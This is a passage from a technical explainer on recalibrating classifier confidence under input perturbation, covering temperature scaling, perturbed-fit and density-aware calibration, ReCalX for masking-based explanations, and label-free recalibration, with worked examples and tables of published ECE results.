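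### Why one temperature cannot suit every strength

Suppose that classifiers A and B each choose between two classes and are equally accurate. To keep the example small, every prediction by one classifier at one strength has the same confidence. With two classes, dividing the scores by T divides the log-odds of the confidence by T, so the temperature that brings a confidence p to an accuracy a is

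$$T = \frac{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)}{\ln\left(a/(1-a)\right)}$$

On clean inputs, A has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, which gives T = 2.944/2.197 = 1.34. B is underconfident, with a confidence of 0.85, which gives T = 0.79. The table shows what happens when the developer keeps these temperatures as the perturbation gets stronger.

| Strength | Accuracy | A before | A after | B before | B after |
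|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mild | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Scaling helps A at every perturbation strength but leaves a 24-point gap at the strongest. A would need a temperature of 1.87 under the mild perturbation and 5.42 under the strong one. If the developer used 5.42 throughout, A's confidence on clean inputs would drop to 0.63, far below its accuracy.

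Scaling makes B worse under both perturbations because a temperature below 1 increases any overconfidence, as it did for the vision-language model in low light. A temperature above 1 worsens calibration if the model is underconfident at a given perturbation strength.

Published results include both patterns. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) found that a temperature fitted on clean data lowered the average ECE under perturbation for nine of 11 image classifiers. It raised the ECE for the other two, from 0.092 to 0.135 for EfficientNetB7 and from 0.063 to 0.143 for an ImageNet version of MobileNetv2. Decker and colleagues tested two network designs on four tabular data sets, and ordinary temperature scaling raised the maximum KL-based error in seven of the eight cases. Some of these networks were probably underconfident on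 clean data, like B.

### Fitting on perturbed validation images

Tomani and colleagues (2021) proposed perturbing the validation images before fitting the calibration method. Their procedure is as follows.

1. Choose ten levels of Gaussian noise so that the network's accuracy falls in roughly equal steps until it reaches chance.
2. For each validation image, pick one of the levels at random and add noise of that size.
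3. Fit temperature scaling, isotonic regression or another method on the resulting mixture, using the original labels.

They tested the fitted methods on 28 other types of perturbation, each at ten strengths. These included rotation, shear and zoom for CIFAR-10, and blur, weather and digital effects for ImageNet. Here are the average ECEs for five of the 11 networks.

| Network | Uncalibrated | Temperature, clean fit | Temperature, perturbed fit | Isotonic, clean fit | Isotonic, perturbed fit |
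|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| EfficientNetB7, ImageNet | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
| Xception, ImageNet | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |

Perturbing the validation images improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks and temperature scaling for nine. For VGG19 on ImageNet, it roughly doubled the ECE of temperature scaling, making it higher than that of the uncalibrated network.

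The perturbed fit also made temperature scaling worse on clean images, where its ECE was about as high as without calibration. Classifier A shows why. Fitting one temperature to an equal mixture of the three perturbation strengths gives T = 2.04, and the gaps become −0.09, −0.02 and +0.15. The gap under the strong perturbation is smaller than before, but A is now underconfident on clean inputs.

Isotonic regression mostly avoided this problem. In the example, A's confidence is 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90 at the three strengths, and a rising curve can map these values to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 exactly. A single temperature lacks that flexibility, and Tomani and colleagues suggest the same explanation. The best-performing form of isotonic regression can change the chosen class, though it barely affected accuracy on ImageNet. A version that always preserves the class was less well calibrated under small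 shifts.

The averages in the table can understate miscalibration because the researchers pooled the ten strengths before computing each ECE, which lets errors of opposite sign cancel. In a single bin, A's three gaps would average 0.01, although their average size is 0.09. The pooled figures may therefore make temperature scaling with the perturbed fit look better than it is, since it replaces errors of one sign with errors of the other. The evidence for isotonic regression is stronger because the researchers also plotted its ECE at each strength on ImageNet, and it stayed low throughout.

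### Using distance from the training data

A recalibration method that uses only the confidence must give the same new value to any two inputs with the same raw confidence. If a clean photograph and a blurred one both have a raw confidence of 0.90, they get the same new value, even if predictions made with that confidence are correct far more often on clean photographs. Tomani and colleagues (2023) introduced *density-aware calibration* (DAC), which also uses information from inside the network and lowers the confidence for inputs that lie far from the training data.

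1. Run training images through the network and save their features, the lists of numbers that its layers compute, at several layers. For ImageNet, 1% of the training images are enough.
2. For a new input x, compute the features at the same layers. At each layer l, measure the distance s_l(x) to the k-th nearest training image. The researchers used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 10 for ImageNet.
3. Combine the distances into a temperature for this input:

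$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x)$$

4. Divide the raw scores by T(x), then apply an ordinary method such as temperature scaling to the result.

The developer chooses the weights w_l that give the lowest squared error on clean validation images. The weights on the distances cannot be negative, so a greater distance never lowers the temperature. Suppose there is one layer and T(x) = 0.6 + 1.5s, where s is the distance. For the dog photograph with scores of 4, 2 and 1, a distance of 0.4 gives T = 1.2 and a confidence of 0.79. A corrupted photograph with the same scores but a distance of 0.8 would have T = 1.8 and a confidence of 0.66.

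Clean images are enough to fit this rule because some of them are unusual. If the network is more overconfident on unusual clean images than on typical ones, the fit gives distance a positive weight, and the formula extends that pattern to corrupted images that lie further away. The pattern may change at those distances, so the extrapolation needs to be tested.

Tomani and colleagues tested whether recalibrated models, including those recalibrated with temperature scaling, stay calibrated under 18 corruptions. They computed the ECE separately at each severity and then averaged the values, so that errors at different severities could not cancel.

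| Network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | With DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.344 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| DenseNet169, ImageNet | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
| BiT-M, ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
| Xception, ImageNet | 0.305 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.038 |

Adding DAC to five calibration methods on 12 networks lowered the average ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations. The exception was a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where the ECE rose from 0.110 to 0.150 with one of the more flexible methods. The benefit varied widely. For Xception, DAC added almost nothing to temperature scaling, and for ViT-B the two together only matched the uncalibrated network. On clean images, DAC often lowered the ECE slightly, and any increases were small.

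The Brier score also improves, but by less. For DenseNet169, DAC lowered the average score only from 0.6505 to 0.6457, partly because adjusting the temperature cannot restore lost accuracy.

DAC depends on corruption moving an input's features away from those of the training data. If a network's features barely change when clouds cover a satellite image, the distance will barely change and the confidence will stay high. Using several layers gives some protection, since an early layer's features may change even when later layers remove the difference. DAC also needs the training images' features and access to the network's hidden layers, so it cannot work with a commercial model that returns only text or probabilities.

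### One temperature for each range of masking

If the strength of the perturbation is known, the system can look up the right temperature. Classifier A would use 1.34, 1.87 and 5.42 at its three strengths and have no gap at any of them. ReCalX, from Decker and colleagues, does this for methods that explain a prediction by masking parts of the input and measuring how the probabilities change.

1. Divide the share of masked features, from 0 to 1, into ranges of equal width. The researchers used ten.
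2. For each range b, take 200 validation inputs and make ten randomly masked copies of each, with a share of masked features inside that range.
3. Choose the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on these 2,000 copies:

$$T_b = \arg\min_{T>0} \sum_{i=1}^{200}\sum_{j=1}^{10} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_{ij};\,T)$$

Here x_ij is the j-th masked copy of input i, y_i is the correct class, and p is the probability the model assigns to this class after scaling.

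4. When explaining a prediction, calculate the masked share of each copy and use the temperature for its range.

The researchers measured the error on at least 5,000 unseen inputs. The table gives the KL-based errors for image classifiers when masking replaces pixels with zeros. The average and maximum are over all masking levels.

| Network | Uncalibrated: average | Maximum | Temperature scaling: average | Maximum | ReCalX: average | Maximum |
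|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.224 | 0.418 | 0.060 | 0.181 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.163 | 0.377 | 0.097 | 0.264 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.094 | 0.262 | 0.117 | 0.306 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.072 | 0.201 | 0.045 | 0.148 | 0.013 | 0.030 |

The ViT's maximum error rose from 0.262 to 0.306 after ordinary temperature scaling and fell to 0.008 with ReCalX. An earlier workshop version by Decker and colleagues reports 0.013 instead of 0.008, so the third decimal place is not very reliable. In that version's graphs for the DenseNet, the ViT and SigLIP, the uncalibrated error tends to grow as more pixels are masked, while the ReCalX error stays low across the whole range.

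The ResNet-50's error is worst at low masking levels, so a formula that always raised the temperature as the masked share grew might make the wrong correction. ReCalX can handle this case because it fits each range separately.

The gains on tabular data were less even. ReCalX reduced the maximum error by 92% for one network but by only 7% for another, although the second network's average error halved. To check whether the explanations also improved, Decker and colleagues removed the three features that an explanation ranked highest in the Electricity data set and retrained the network. The loss rose by 33% with rankings from the recalibrated model and by 24% with the original rankings, so the recalibrated model was better at identifying the features that mattered.

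ReCalX can use the perturbation strength directly because the explanation method creates every masked copy and controls how much is hidden. For a foggy photograph from a street camera, the strength is unknown. The camera's operator might measure brightness, but blur is harder to judge, and several problems may occur together. A wrong estimate can do more harm than leaving the model unadjusted. If the system mistook a clean photograph for a strongly perturbed one, A's confidence would drop from 0.95 to 0.63.

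### Perturbations the method has not seen

ReCalX fits and tests its temperatures with the same kind of masking. This is reasonable because the explanation method will use that masking too, but the results do not show that the temperatures would work for another perturbation. DenseNet121's maximum error before calibration was 0.377 with zero masking and 0.071 with blur, so temperatures fitted with one would probably be wrong for the other.

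The same doubt applies to any method fitted on perturbed data. Tomani and colleagues (2023) object that perturbing the validation set requires a strong assumption about future shifts, may work only for a narrow range of them, and can worsen calibration on clean data.

The 2021 study partly answers this objection, because it fitted its method on Gaussian noise and tested it on other perturbations. Some of these, such as shot noise and impulse noise, look much like Gaussian noise. Rotation and shear are harder tests, and the method improved calibration on them too. It also lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs that show familiar objects from new angles and on new backgrounds.

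A tester can make this check stricter by leaving out one whole corruption family at a time. For example, they could fit on noise, blur and digital effects, test on weather, and then repeat with each of the other families left out. Each family needs its own before-and-after curve, since a large gain on one could hide a loss on another. The developer fits DAC only on clean images, so every corruption is held out.

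Whether the worse calibration on clean data is acceptable depends on how often the system receives perturbed inputs. With the mixed temperature of 2.04, the size of A's gap is 0.09 on clean inputs and 0.15 on strongly perturbed ones, compared with zero and 0.24 with the clean temperature of 1.34. If the system receives only these two kinds of input, the mixed temperature gives a smaller average gap size only when more than half of them are strongly perturbed. The Gaussian process in the satellite study involved a similar trade-off.

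### Recalibrating without labels from the shifted data

Operators often have many unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, and several papers from 2026 try to recalibrate with those alone. These methods all need some further assumption. For example, if a model has a confidence of 0.8 on 1,000 blurred photographs, its accuracy could be 80% or 60%, and the photographs and confidences would be the same either way.

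*Importance weighting* gives more weight to labelled clean examples that resemble the new inputs, then fits the calibration method on the weighted set. It assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* points out that the clean data must also cover every kind of input in the new data. Strong perturbation breaks that condition, because a set of sharp photographs may contain nothing that resembles a heavily blurred one. Even with some overlap, a few examples can receive huge weights and make the result unstable.

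Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, look for a weaker condition and prove that a shift of this kind leaves calibration unchanged exactly when, at each confidence level, the average true probability of each class is the same in the old and new data. The inputs can still change a great deal. For example, if photographs taken at dusk replace ones taken at noon but predictions made with 0.8 confidence are right just as often, the calibration gap at 0.8 stays the same.

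Dong and colleagues' training method is meant to bring about this condition. A second output layer estimates the class probabilities for each input, and training penalizes differences between its average estimates on old and new inputs with similar confidence. This requires no labels for the new inputs. However, the second layer learns from labelled old inputs, so if blur makes its estimates too optimistic, the penalty could be small even though the classifier is still overconfident.

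A simpler method is to estimate the accuracy on the new data and choose a temperature to match. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) develops this method for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and notes that the correction is only as reliable as the accuracy estimate. If the developer sets mean confidence equal to the estimate, any error in the estimate becomes the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Under the strong perturbation, an estimate of 0.75 for classifier A would leave it overconfident by 15 points.

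Other methods use a second model's confidence to correct the first. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a reference model to fit the correction on unlabelled validation data, and the system doesn't need the reference model afterwards. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adjusts the temperature of large image-text models on the new data, using an ordinary classifier as a guide. The paper notes that such a classifier typically becomes somewhat overconfident under shift. The image-text models start out underconfident, so matching the classifier's confidence may still help, but it could also make them overconfident.

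Label-free recalibration can also help when the model changes but the inputs do not. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studies a language model that trains repeatedly on its own output. In one version of the training, keeping an old temperature gave an ECE of 0.147, and choosing a new one without labels reduced it to 0.094. This result is encouraging for systems that drift over time, but the experiment did not test perturbed inputs.

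Recalibration can also use imperfect labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) estimates the true accuracy in each bin from labels with a known error rate, then chooses the temperature. The method assumes that, for a given true class, the mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the network's predictions. That assumption would fail if the labels came from another network that makes the same mistakes under the same blur.

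*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that when nothing restricts the shift, a developer needs some correct labels from the new data. The paper is about prediction sets, which are lists of classes that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, but the blurred photographs above show that calibration has the same problem. For a basic check, 200 correctly labelled photographs can be enough. At an accuracy near 60%, they give a 95% interval of about 7 points on either side, which is narrow enough to tell 60% from 80%.
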